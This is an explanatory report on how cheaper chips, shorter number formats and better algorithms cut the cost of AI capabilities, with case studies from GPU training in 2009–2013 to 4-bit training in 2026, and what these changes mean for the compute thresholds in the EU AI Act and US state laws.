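# Changes in hardware, number formats and algorithms that made AI capabilities far cheaper, and what they mean for compute thresholds in law

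## What a capability costs and what a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a law presumes that an AI model is risky, or places duties on the company that trained it. The European Union puts its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and three American states put theirs ten times higher. These thresholds stay fixed until someone amends them, even as the cost of any particular AI capability falls. Training a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, as Pilz, Heim and Brown reported in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

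How well a fixed compute threshold works after the cost of a capability falls depends on why it fell. Some improvements reduce the number of operations a task needs. Others only make each operation cheaper, or move the work to where it does not count toward the legal threshold.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. Training changes the parameters until the model does its task well. A language model is trained on text, which software first splits into tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The model predicts the next token, and the training program measures how wrong the prediction was and slightly adjusts every parameter. A large training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

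Training an AI model consists of arithmetic. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of that arithmetic, such as a multiplication or an addition, and training compute is the total number of operations that training takes. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled.

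A rule of thumb links the total to the size of the model and the amount of text. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some incoming number and adds the result to a running sum. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts that pair as two operations, which is also how chip makers usually rate their products. Reading a token therefore takes about 2 operations per parameter. Learning from it takes a second pass, backwards through the model, to find out how much each parameter contributed to the error. The backward pass costs about 4 operations per parameter, because, as *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) explains, the program must trace the error both to the inputs of each layer and to its parameters. Together that makes 6:

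training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Six times 3.8 billion times 3.3 trillion is about 7.5 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/130 of the European threshold. The formula suits dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, and it leaves out the extra arithmetic that very long inputs require.

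The same total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the early 2020s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at top speed. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about a thousand such chips a year, or two thousand if they reach half their top speed, as the Commission assumes in its examples.

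### Two factors in the price of a capability

A capability, for the purpose of comparing costs, is a measured level of performance that stays fixed while methods change: a test score, an average prediction error, a chess rating. What it costs to train a model to that level is a product of two things:

cost of a capability = operations needed × price per operation

Pilz and colleagues formalize this. An amount of money *i* buys *b* = *f*h(*i*) operations, where *f*h depends on the hardware. Those operations yield performance *p* = *f*a(*b*), where *f*a depends on the algorithm. Performance as a function of money is therefore *p* = *f*a(*f*h(*i*)). For a fixed *p*, the algorithm determines how many operations the capability needs, and the hardware determines what each operation costs.

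In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost roughly $7 million and 10^26 cost $70 million, or about 70 cents per 10^18 operations. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and they counted only the final training run, without staff or failed experiments, so real budgets are larger. In the California Legislature's analysis of its 2025 AI bill, the bill's author described companies at the 10^26 level as spending "hundreds of millions of dollars".

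The identity roughly holds in the ImageNet case. According to Pilz and colleagues, the operations available per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the operations needed for 93% accuracy every nine months. Over the four years from 2017 to 2021, that is a factor of 4 from hardware and about 40 from algorithms, or about 160 together. The actual price fell by a factor of at least 200, which is close given how approximate both trends are. Counting training operations would have captured only the factor of 40 from algorithms.

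### Three kinds of substrate switch

A substrate switch is a change of hardware, number format or algorithm that cuts the cost of an existing capability by about ten times or more. The European and American compute thresholds also differ by a factor of ten, so a single switch can reduce a capability's cost by as large a factor as the one separating the two thresholds.

Some changes lower the price per operation. A new type of chip may do the same arithmetic for less money. A shorter number format, which stores each number in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32, lets a chip process more numbers in the same time. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that hardware support for such formats raised operations per dollar by up to ten times. Training the model still takes the same number of multiplications and additions, so its training compute does not change.

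Other changes, such as a better architecture or training method, reach the same score with fewer operations on the same chips. Researchers often express the saving as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. This gain depends on the scale at which they compare the methods.

Another group of changes moves computation out of the training run. Some move it to inference, which means running a finished model to get answers. A developer can train a smaller model and have it write out long chains of reasoning, or produce many answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) shows how large the effect could be, using illustrative figures, not measurements, for a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass but only 10^24 when it works longer on each answer.

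*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by Epoch AI and policy staff at Google DeepMind, reports measured scores for two OpenAI models on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. GPT-4o scored 48%, and the reasoning model o1 scored 77% at its high setting. Epoch AI assumes that o1 was trained from GPT-4o and thinks the extra training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original training compute, but both are guesses. The gain came partly from this training and partly from longer thinking at inference.

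The compute behind a capability can also be spent on a different model. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A count of the student's operations leaves out the teacher's training, which made that result possible.

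Shifting cost between training and inference does not always save money. A developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. A widely used system can spend far more compute on inference than on training, according to the Institute for Law & AI's article. Long reasoning is therefore worth its cost for a model that answers a few valuable questions, but may not be for one with hundreds of millions of users. Distillation is better suited to heavy use, because the teacher is expensive and the savings from running a cheap student recover that expense over many answers.

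### Why the laws count training operations

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on models above 10^26 operations until President Trump revoked it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now use the same threshold to define a "frontier model", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

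These legislators wanted to identify the models most likely to do large-scale harm, using an indicator that a company could measure early and a regulator could check. Training compute is a reasonable candidate because of the scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors as their training compute grows. Smaller errors tend to bring more capability, which tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, concede that none of these links is perfect and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The computer scientist Sara Hooker goes further, arguing, in Ansari's account, that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor always in the same direction.

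The practical advantages are less controversial. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, so, as the Commission points out, a law needs one threshold instead of two. Developers plan a run before reserving thousands of chips for it, so they know the number in advance, and duties such as protecting the model from theft can begin before the model exists. Outsiders can verify the number because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can confirm a total without seeing the architecture or the training data. Large amounts of compute are expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

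Tests of what a model can do measure what matters more directly than compute does, but they are less practical in every respect. They come after the developer has paid for training, evaluators disagree about how to run them, and a company can deliberately tune a model to do badly. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, prefers thresholds based on capabilities but accepts compute thresholds until such alternatives mature. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommends that if lawmakers use compute thresholds, they use them as a cheap first filter and follow up with closer scrutiny.

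A substrate switch does little to weaken the practical case for using compute, since operations can still be counted and developers still plan their runs. It does weaken two of the other reasons for using it. When operations are cheaper, a developer need not be rich to cross the threshold. Better algorithms, and computation that moves out of training, also mean that a given total no longer corresponds to a given capability.

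### One price cut, different legal results

As an invented example, suppose that training a model to pass a demanding chemistry examination takes 2 × 10^25 operations. At 70 cents per 10^18 operations, the training costs $14 million, which a large company can afford but not a small one with $1.4 million. Then suppose that one switch, to new hardware, a new number format or a new algorithm, cuts the cost by a factor of ten.

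| What changes | Operations to train the model | Price per 10^18 operations | Training cost | Position relative to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 × 10^25 | $0.70 | $14 million | Above |
| Cheaper operations | 2 × 10^25 | $0.07 | $1.4 million | Above |
| Fewer operations | 2 × 10^24 | $0.70 | $1.4 million | Below |
| Cost moves to inference | 2 × 10^24 | $0.70 | $1.4 million, plus dearer answers | Below |

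If operations become cheaper, the small company trains the model, crosses the European threshold of 10^25 operations and takes on the same duties as its large competitor. If a better algorithm arrives instead, the small company spends the same $1.4 million and gets a model that passes the same examination, but stays below the threshold by a factor of five. The large company probably goes on spending $14 million. In either case, that buys a stronger model than before, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect, and the model is still above the threshold. A threshold can therefore continue to cover the leaders' newest models long after it has stopped covering new models that match what the leaders could do two years earlier.

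Under-coverage occurs when models capable enough to matter fall below a threshold. With the better algorithm, the small company's model is an example if passing that examination is dangerous. To keep catching the same capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold as fast as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of that pace, which range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year.

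Over-coverage occurs when a threshold catches many models that are no longer exceptional. It grows as operations get cheaper and companies spend more. In June 2025, Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 operations (repeated in Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

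The two failures can occur together, and fixing one worsens the other. Lowering the threshold as a capability comes to need less compute covers more small companies and university groups, while raising it to spare them exempts more models that have the capability. Heim and Koessler describe this as a possible dilemma for regulators.

How serious each failure is depends on the law's purpose. If the law aims to find every model above a fixed level of danger, under-coverage is the main worry, and many models above the threshold may only mean that dangerous models have become common. If it aims to watch the newest and least understood models, over-coverage wastes the regulator's attention, and an old capability slipping below the threshold matters less. The AI Act is closer to the second aim because it defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The California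 Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) also concentrates on the frontier, but includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and require further legislation.

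## From processor clusters to graphics chips, 2009 to 2013

Between 2009 and 2013, researchers moved neural network training from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which had been designed for video games. The networks needed about as many multiplications and additions as before, but each operation became much cheaper. A group at Stanford University used three computers to repeat an experiment that Google had run on a thousand.

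### Why the arithmetic suits a graphics chip

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its parameters and adds up the results. Doing this for a whole layer and a batch of training images is a matrix multiplication. One table of numbers holds the images, another holds the parameters, and each entry in the resulting table is one neuron's sum for one image. No entry depends on any other, so thousands of arithmetic units can carry out the same steps at the same time on different numbers. The chip can also reuse the numbers it fetches from memory. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables takes a billion multiplications but involves only two million input numbers, so each number is used a thousand times.

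Drawing a picture has a similar structure, because a chip can calculate each pixel separately. A general-purpose processor has to run any program quickly, including programs in which each step depends on the last. Its designers use much of the chip for predicting the next instruction and storing recent data nearby, which leaves room for only a few cores, the parts that do the calculating.

*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010) compares two chips of the period. Intel's Core i7-960 processor had four cores and a top speed of 102 billion operations per second. Nvidia's GTX 280 graphics chip had 240 simple arithmetic units and a top speed of 311 to 933 billion operations per second, depending on how much of its special circuitry a task could use. These arithmetic speeds are for 32-bit numbers. The GTX 280 could also read its memory more than four times as fast,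 at 141 gigabytes per second against 32. Neither chip had the specialised matrix units that later chips added.

Nvidia's release of its CUDA programming system in 2007 let programmers use this speed for other purposes (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). They still had to limit the time spent copying data to and from the graphics card. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng 2009) reports that when a program sent two 1,000-by-1,000 tables to a card, multiplied them and fetched the answer, the arithmetic took only 0.5% of the time and copying took the rest. The paper's solution was to keep all the parameters in the card's memory throughout training and send the images over in large batches.

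### A 73-fold speed-up and a 2.5-fold one

Raina and colleagues trained deep belief networks, an early kind of neural network that learns one layer at a time from unlabelled images. They compared a GTX 280 graphics card with the two-core, 3.16-gigahertz processor in the same computer, which ran the faster of two highly tuned matrix libraries. The card was 13 times as fast for a layer with 0.6 million parameters and 73 times as fast for one with 45 million, where a million training examples took 29 minutes instead of a day and a half. The speedup was only about 10 times for networks in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, because they break the work into many small matrices. A four-layer network with 100 million parameters, which would have taken several weeks to train, took about a day.

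The rise from 13 to 73 is due more to the processor than to the card. From the smallest layer to the largest, the processor's running time per parameter rose by a factor of 3.3, while the card's fell by a factor of 1.7. The processor's second core also cut the running time on the smallest layer by only 12%.

Lee and colleagues at Intel compared the same graphics card with the four-core i7-960 processor on 14 computing tasks, tuning the code for both chips. The card was 2.5 times as fast on average. It was 3.9 times as fast in matrix multiplication, the task closest to neural-network training (364 billion operations per second against 94 billion), and 2.8 times as fast in convolution, a common image-filtering step. An earlier team had claimed a factor of 114 for a simulation of flowing liquid, but this fell to 5 after the Intel engineers spread the processor's work over all its cores and rearranged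 the data in memory.

Intel sells processors, so its engineers had an interest in finding a small speed advantage for graphics chips. But they left out the time for copying data to the card, which favours the graphics chip. Computerworld's *battle lines drawn over parallel processing* points out that one of Intel's fastest desktop processors still lost to an older graphics card. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel*, Nvidia's spokesman Andy Keane replied that the real myth was that any developer could easily get more speed from a multicore processor.

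Keane had a point, because even the Stanford researchers, who were experts using a well-tuned library, got little from a second core on small networks. The 73-fold speed-up was real for someone choosing a machine in 2009 if the alternative was months of rewriting processor code. But Intel's factor of about 4 is a more believable measure of what the chip itself contributed.

### A thousand machines and three

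The best-known experiment on ordinary processors came from a team at Google and Stanford. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer network on 10 million still images from YouTube videos. Although the images had no labels, one of the network's neurons came to respond to human faces. Used as a face detector, that neuron was right 81.7% of the time on a test where always answering "no face" scores 64.8%.

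The network had a billion parameters, at least ten times as many as other large networks of the time. The team split each copy of it across 169 machines with 16 cores each and ran five copies at once on different parts of the data. The copies sent corrections to central servers, which kept the current parameters. Within each machine, some cores did arithmetic while others only read data or sent it to other machines.

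Andrew Ng, who had worked on both the 2009 study and the Google experiment, then helped repeat the Google experiment on graphics chips. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) closely copied the nine-layer design and collected their own 10 million YouTube images. They trained this network on three machines, each with four Nvidia GTX 680 cards, and a much larger one on 16 such machines.

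| | Le and colleagues | Coates and colleagues, smaller network | Coates and colleagues, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 3 | 16 |
| Main arithmetic hardware | 16,000 processor cores | 12 graphics chips | 64 graphics chips |
| Training time | 3 days | "a couple of days" | About 3 days |
| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.8 billion | 11.2 billion |
| Accuracy on faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
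| Accuracy on human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Accuracy on cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |
| Approximate hardware cost | $1 million | $20,000 | No figure |

The accuracies can be roughly compared because the Stanford group weighted its test to match the earlier test's mix of faces and other pictures. The smaller network did better on faces and bodies and slightly worse on cats, so the two networks were about equally capable.

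The costs are much less certain. Both figures come from The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013), which took them from *Wired*. The article links the $20,000 to the full cluster of 16 servers, but that would be only $1,250 for each server with its four graphics cards. It is a more plausible price for three machines. Google's $1 million is $1,000 per machine, which is very little for a 16-core server, so the true figure may have been higher. The best available estimate is that the cost fell by a factor of about 50, based on the purchase price of the hardware and excluding electricity and the programmers' time.

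### What the chip contributed

NVIDIA's *Accelerating AI with GPUs* compares the 12 graphics chips with the 2,000 processors in Google's system. That is about 167 processors for every graphics chip, far more than the difference between the chips can explain.

In the Intel measurements, one core of the i7-960 did about 23 billion operations per second on well-tuned matrix multiplication. At that rate, Google's 16,000 cores would together have done about 376 trillion. The 12 graphics chips did just under 10 trillion, based on the roughly 800 billion each that Coates and colleagues measured for their main calculations. By this rough estimate, Google's cluster was in theory about 40 times as fast as the system that replaced it, and about 25 of its machines should have been enough to do the same work.

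Google's cores may well have been slower than Intel's desktop chip, and 25 machines would have needed to exchange data fast enough to keep them all busy. Even so, a large part of the saving seems to have come from using the hardware better, and a smaller part from the graphics chip itself. At *The Register*'s prices, 25 of Google's machines would have cost about $25,000, not much more than the Stanford system.

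The Stanford group handled communication between machines better. A graphics chip could compute the corrections for one training image in milliseconds, but copying a gigabyte of parameters to another machine over ordinary Ethernet would have taken at least eight seconds. The group therefore connected its servers with InfiniBand, a much faster type of network used in supercomputers. Doing the arithmetic on a few machines also reduced the amount of data sent between them.

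Better code also increased speed. The group's first program for the central matrix multiplication ran at 300 billion operations per second on chips capable of more than a trillion. The researchers then arranged the neurons in blocks, with every neuron in a block taking input from the same patch of the image, so that each block became a small, dense matrix multiplication. This raised the speed to 885 billion operations per second on the same chip. It required a small change to the network, intended to speed up the arithmetic rather than reduce the number of operations.

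Better code and faster connections lower the price per operation, just as a new chip does, but they are harder to see from outside. Someone who tracked only chip prices and top speeds would have missed much of this fall in cost.

### AlexNet and the spread of graphics chips

A competition result in 2012 persuaded most specialists in image recognition to change their methods, which neither earlier experiment had done. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, describes the winning network, now known as AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

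AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. According to Hsu, the computer was in Alex Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Each card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers split the network between the two and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers.

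Graphics chips were only part of the reason for AlexNet's result. DanNet, a network also trained on them, had won four image-recognition contests in 2011, but on smaller collections of pictures, and it had not changed the field. AlexNet learned from ImageNet's far larger collection. It also saved computation through an algorithmic change, a simpler formula for the output of each neuron. A small test network using this formula reached a given error rate in a sixth of the training steps.

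Krizhevsky and colleagues published their code for graphics chips, so others did not have to repeat the tuning. According to Hsu, almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all of them did afterwards.

### The same operations, within reach of more people

The rule of thumb for training compute gives a rough count for the two YouTube experiments, with images in place of tokens. It applies because these networks use each parameter at only one position in the image. Six operations times a billion parameters times 10 million images makes 6 × 10^16 operations for one pass through Google's data. The same calculation gives 1.1 × 10^17 for the smaller of the Stanford networks. That is nearly double because the network was larger than Google's; the change of chip did not affect the count.

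A law passed in 2011 with a compute threshold of 10^16 operations would have covered Google's network and, two years later, Stanford's version. It would also have covered AlexNet, which took roughly 5 × 10^17 operations to train. Processing one photograph took AlexNet about 1.4 billion operations, training tripled that, and the program went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. The European threshold is 20 million times higher than AlexNet's total. Later algorithms reached AlexNet's accuracy with far fewer operations, but the switch to graphics chips did not by itself bring any model below the 10^16 threshold.

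Estimating training compute from the hardware would have been less reliable. Google's 16,000 cores, running for three days at half the top speed of Intel's desktop chip, could have performed about 5 × 10^19 operations, more than 800 times the formula's figure for one pass through the images. Unless the program made hundreds of passes, most of that capacity was idle or used to move data. A regulator who knew only the size of the cluster and the length of the run could have overestimated the training compute by a factor of a hundred or more.

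The lower price of computing also made it easier to cross a compute threshold without gaining any capability. The larger Stanford network needed about six times as many operations per pass as the smaller one, yet it scored lower on faces, bodies and cats. The group had not found a design that made good use of the extra size.

The biggest change was in who could train such a model. Coates and colleagues thought that Google's cluster was probably beyond the means of most researchers in the field. A university laboratory could cross the hypothetical threshold with $20,000 of hardware, and a graduate student could do it at home with two $500 graphics cards. The law would still have covered every one of these models, but legislators who meant it for a few large companies would have ended up regulating much of academic computer vision.

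## From 32-bit to 4-bit numbers in training

After the move to graphics chips, engineers made each operation cheaper again by using fewer bits for each number. AlexNet's parameters used 32 bits each. Developers later moved to 16 bits and then 8, and in 2026 Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion parameters mostly in 4 bits. None of these steps reduced the number of multiplications and additions in a training run.

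### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2. One bit gives the sign. The exponent bits give a power of two, which sets the rough size, and the mantissa bits give the digits. For example, 2.6 is +1.3 × 2^1. Binary digits cannot express 1.3 exactly, and the approximation gets worse as the mantissa gets shorter. A one-bit mantissa allows only 1 and 1.5, so 1.3 becomes 1.5, and 2.6 becomes 3.

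| Format | Sign, exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | 2.6 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1, 8, 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.5999999 | 0.000004% |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 2.5996 | 0.015% |
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 1, 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.59375 | 0.24% |
| 8-bit (E4M3) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2.5 | 3.8% |
| 4-bit (E2M1) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 3 | 15% |

Short numbers save chip area and energy because a chip multiplies two mantissas much as people do long multiplication, multiplying each digit of one by each digit of the other. The mantissa of a 32-bit number has 24 binary digits, counting a leading 1 that the format leaves out, so multiplying two of them takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-digit products. In bfloat16 it takes 64, and in the 4-bit format only 4. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that multiplying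 8-bit integers can take up to six times less energy and area than multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers. A memory chip also delivers a limited number of bits per second, so numbers half as long arrive twice as fast.

### 8-bit answers on Google's first TPU

The first large saving came in inference. In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its data centres. Its engineers responded with the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip built mainly to multiply matrices of 8-bit integers. Google began using it in 2015.

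Developers still trained their networks in floating point, then rounded the finished parameters to 8-bit integers. This step, called quantization, usually left the answers good enough. The TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 units, each doing one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. At 700 million ticks per second, the grid could do 92 trillion operations per second. Numbers passed directly from one unit to the next, which saved energy because reading a large memory takes much more energy than arithmetic.

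Jouppi and colleagues tested Google's TPU on six of the company's neural networks. It was on average 15 to 30 times as fast as an Intel server processor and an Nvidia K80 graphics chip of the same period, and it did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt. The engineers were measuring their own company's chip, and they ran the K80 below its highest clock speed because the servers could not have cooled it at full speed.

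The number format accounts for only part of this advantage. With 16-bit numbers, the TPU ran at a quarter of its top speed, or about 23 trillion operations per second, which is still eight times the K80's 2.8 trillion in 32-bit arithmetic. Much of the remaining difference came from leaving out circuits that a general-purpose chip needs. Control logic took up 2% of the TPU.

### 16-bit training and the corrections that vanish

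Training is harder to do with short numbers because it consists of many tiny corrections. Suppose a parameter equals 1 and each training step should add 0.0004. In FP16 the next number above 1 is about 1.001, so the sum rounds back to 1. After a thousand steps the parameter is still 1 instead of 1.4.

Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, solved this by keeping a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits. The program rounds the parameters to 16 bits for the multiplications, which are most of the work, and adds the corrections to the master copy. Without the master copy, a Mandarin speech-recognition model lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms. The researchers also had the chip add up the products of 16-bit numbers in 32 bits, because some networks did worse without this.

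Many gradients, the numbers the program uses to correct each parameter, are also too small for FP16, which rounds anything much below 6 × 10^-8 to zero. Loss scaling addresses this by multiplying the model's measured error by a constant, such as 8, before the backward pass. Every gradient is then eight times as large, and the program divides by 8 before it changes the parameters. An object-detection network that failed to train in FP16 without scaling scored 77.1% with a factor of 8, compared with 76.9% in 32 bits. On ImageNet, six networks came within about 0.3 percentage points of their 32-bit scores or beat them.

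Loss scaling requires care, because too large a factor pushes gradients past FP16's upper limit of 65,504. Google's bfloat16 format mostly avoids this problem because it has as many exponent bits as a 32-bit number, and so the same range, but it has three fewer mantissa bits than FP16. Google first used it to reduce traffic between machines in DistBelief, an early system for training across many computers.

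Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues at Intel and Facebook trained image, speech, translation and recommendation models in bfloat16 without loss scaling or changes to other settings (*A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, 2019). AlexNet reached 57.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% in 32 bits, and ResNet-50, a newer image network, matched its 32-bit score. The researchers emulated bfloat16 on 32-bit hardware, so their results are evidence about accuracy but not speed.

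### A separate scale for each group of numbers

With 8 bits, a single scaling factor for the whole network is no longer enough, because it cannot correct for differences in size between the gradients in one table and those in another (*Unit Scaling*, 2023). Developers therefore gave each table its own factor, and later did the same for each block of 32 numbers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model largely in 8 bits in 2024. By September 2025, 8-bit training was common enough that Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* used it as the baseline.

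That paper describes a 4-bit format, NVFP4. Apart from the sign, 4 bits can express only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. NVFP4 therefore stores an 8-bit scale with every block of 16 numbers, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. The scale multiplies the eight values so that 6 represents the largest number in the block. An additional 32-bit scale applies to the whole table.

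If the largest number in a block is 3.75, the block's scale is 3.75 / 6 = 0.625. The number 2.6 then becomes 2.6 / 0.625 = 4.16, which rounds to 4, and the chip converts it back to 4 × 0.625 = 2.5. The error is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for plain 4-bit rounding. If the block also contained 96, the scale would be 96 / 6 = 16, and 2.6 would become 0.16 and round to zero. NVFP4 uses smaller blocks than earlier 4-bit formats so that an outlier like this affects fewer numbers.

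Nvidia needed four further measures to keep training stable:

- About 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, stay in 16 bits.
- Before calculating the corrections to the parameters, the program mixes the numbers in groups of 16 by adding and subtracting them in a partly random pattern (a random Hadamard transform). This spreads an outlier over the whole group, and the mixing cancels out in the final product.
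- Each 16-by-16 square of parameters shares one scale, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded values.
- Gradients round up or down at random, in proportion to their distance from each neighbour. A gradient of 2.6 becomes 3 in 60% of cases and 2 in 40%, so the average stays at 2.6.

Nvidia tested the method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit model's loss, its average prediction error, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model scored lower on coding, 56.7% against 59.5%. Nvidia thinks this gap may be noise in the tests.

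### 4-bit training in 2026

Nvidia has since used the format for models it released. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained on 25 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a larger model trained on 20 trillion tokens, and Nvidia believes this is the largest successful 4-bit run so far. Ultra is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token, in this case 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters.

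To measure how the 4-bit format affected loss, Nvidia copied the partly trained Ultra model at three points and trained each copy on another 74 billion tokens in 16 bits. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This check is indirect, because the copies had been trained in 4 bits until then. Ultra's training also became unstable late in the run, but switching to 16 bits did not help, so the 4-bit format was probably not the cause.

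Rounding does affect the gradients. In a smaller model trained on a trillion tokens, Nvidia found about three times as many gradients equal to zero with 4-bit training as with 16-bit. The number returned to normal when training switched back to 16 bits.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues combined the best parts of several 4-bit methods and compared the result with 16-bit training over a trillion tokens (*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, 2026). Their method's loss was 0.8% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts and 1.2% higher for a dense model with 8 billion parameters. When they put every layer of the dense model into 4 bits, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They found that weaker methods often look better at first and that the ranking settles only well after 150 billion tokens, so short experiments can mislead. In their view there is "still no definitive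 solution".

Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips that run 4-bit arithmetic fast. But it has published Ultra's parameters, data and training recipe, so others can check much of the work.

### Peak speed and actual savings

The table shows peak speeds in trillions of floating-point operations per second. The K80 figure is the one Google used. The rest come from Nvidia's data sheets and exclude the higher speeds Nvidia quotes for matrices in which half the entries are zero.

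| Chip | Year | 32-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K80 (one of two chips on the card) | 2014 | 2.8 | – | – | – |
| V100 | 2017 | 16 | 125 | – | – |
| A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | – | – |
| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – |
| GB200 (per graphics chip) | 2024 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300 (per graphics chip) | 2025 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

From the V100 to the GB300, 32-bit speed rose about fivefold, while speed in each chip's shortest format rose 120-fold. Only part of that difference comes from shorter numbers. The V100 was eight times as fast in 16 bits as in 32 mainly because Nvidia had added matrix units, circuits that multiply small tables of numbers in one step, which worked on 16-bit inputs. The effect of length alone is easier to see on the GB200, where each halving of the number's length doubles the speed. Older chips gain much less from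 a 4-bit model. According to Nvidia, the H100's generation has no 4-bit matrix units, so the software stores the parameters in 4 bits but calculates with 16-bit inputs.

Real speed-ups are smaller than these ratios, partly because some layers stay in 16 bits. If 15% of the work runs at the old speed and the rest runs four times as fast, training takes 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of the original time, a speed-up of 2.8 times before any delays in moving data.

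Each low-precision operation also contributes less to learning. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models in formats of 3 to 16 bits. They found that a model trained in *P* bits performs like a smaller model with more precise numbers:

effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))^3

Here γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The cube is there because rounding affects three sets of numbers: the parameters, the values that pass between layers, and the stored values that the model uses to look back at earlier text. Kumar and colleagues assume that cost is proportional to the number of bits:

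cost = (6/16) × parameters × training tokens × *P*

At 16 bits, this is the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter and token.

With γ set to 4 for illustration, the effective share of the parameters is 95% at 16 bits, 65% at 8 and 25% at 4. An 8-bit operation takes half as long as a 16-bit one, so a given budget covers twice as many, but the smaller effective share reduces the gain to a factor of 2 × 65/95 = 1.4. At 4 bits the gain is a factor of 4 × 25/95 = 1.1, so nearly all of the fourfold speed-up is lost. The best length in this example is 7.6 bits, in line with the 7 to 8 bits that Kumar and colleagues estimated from their experiments.

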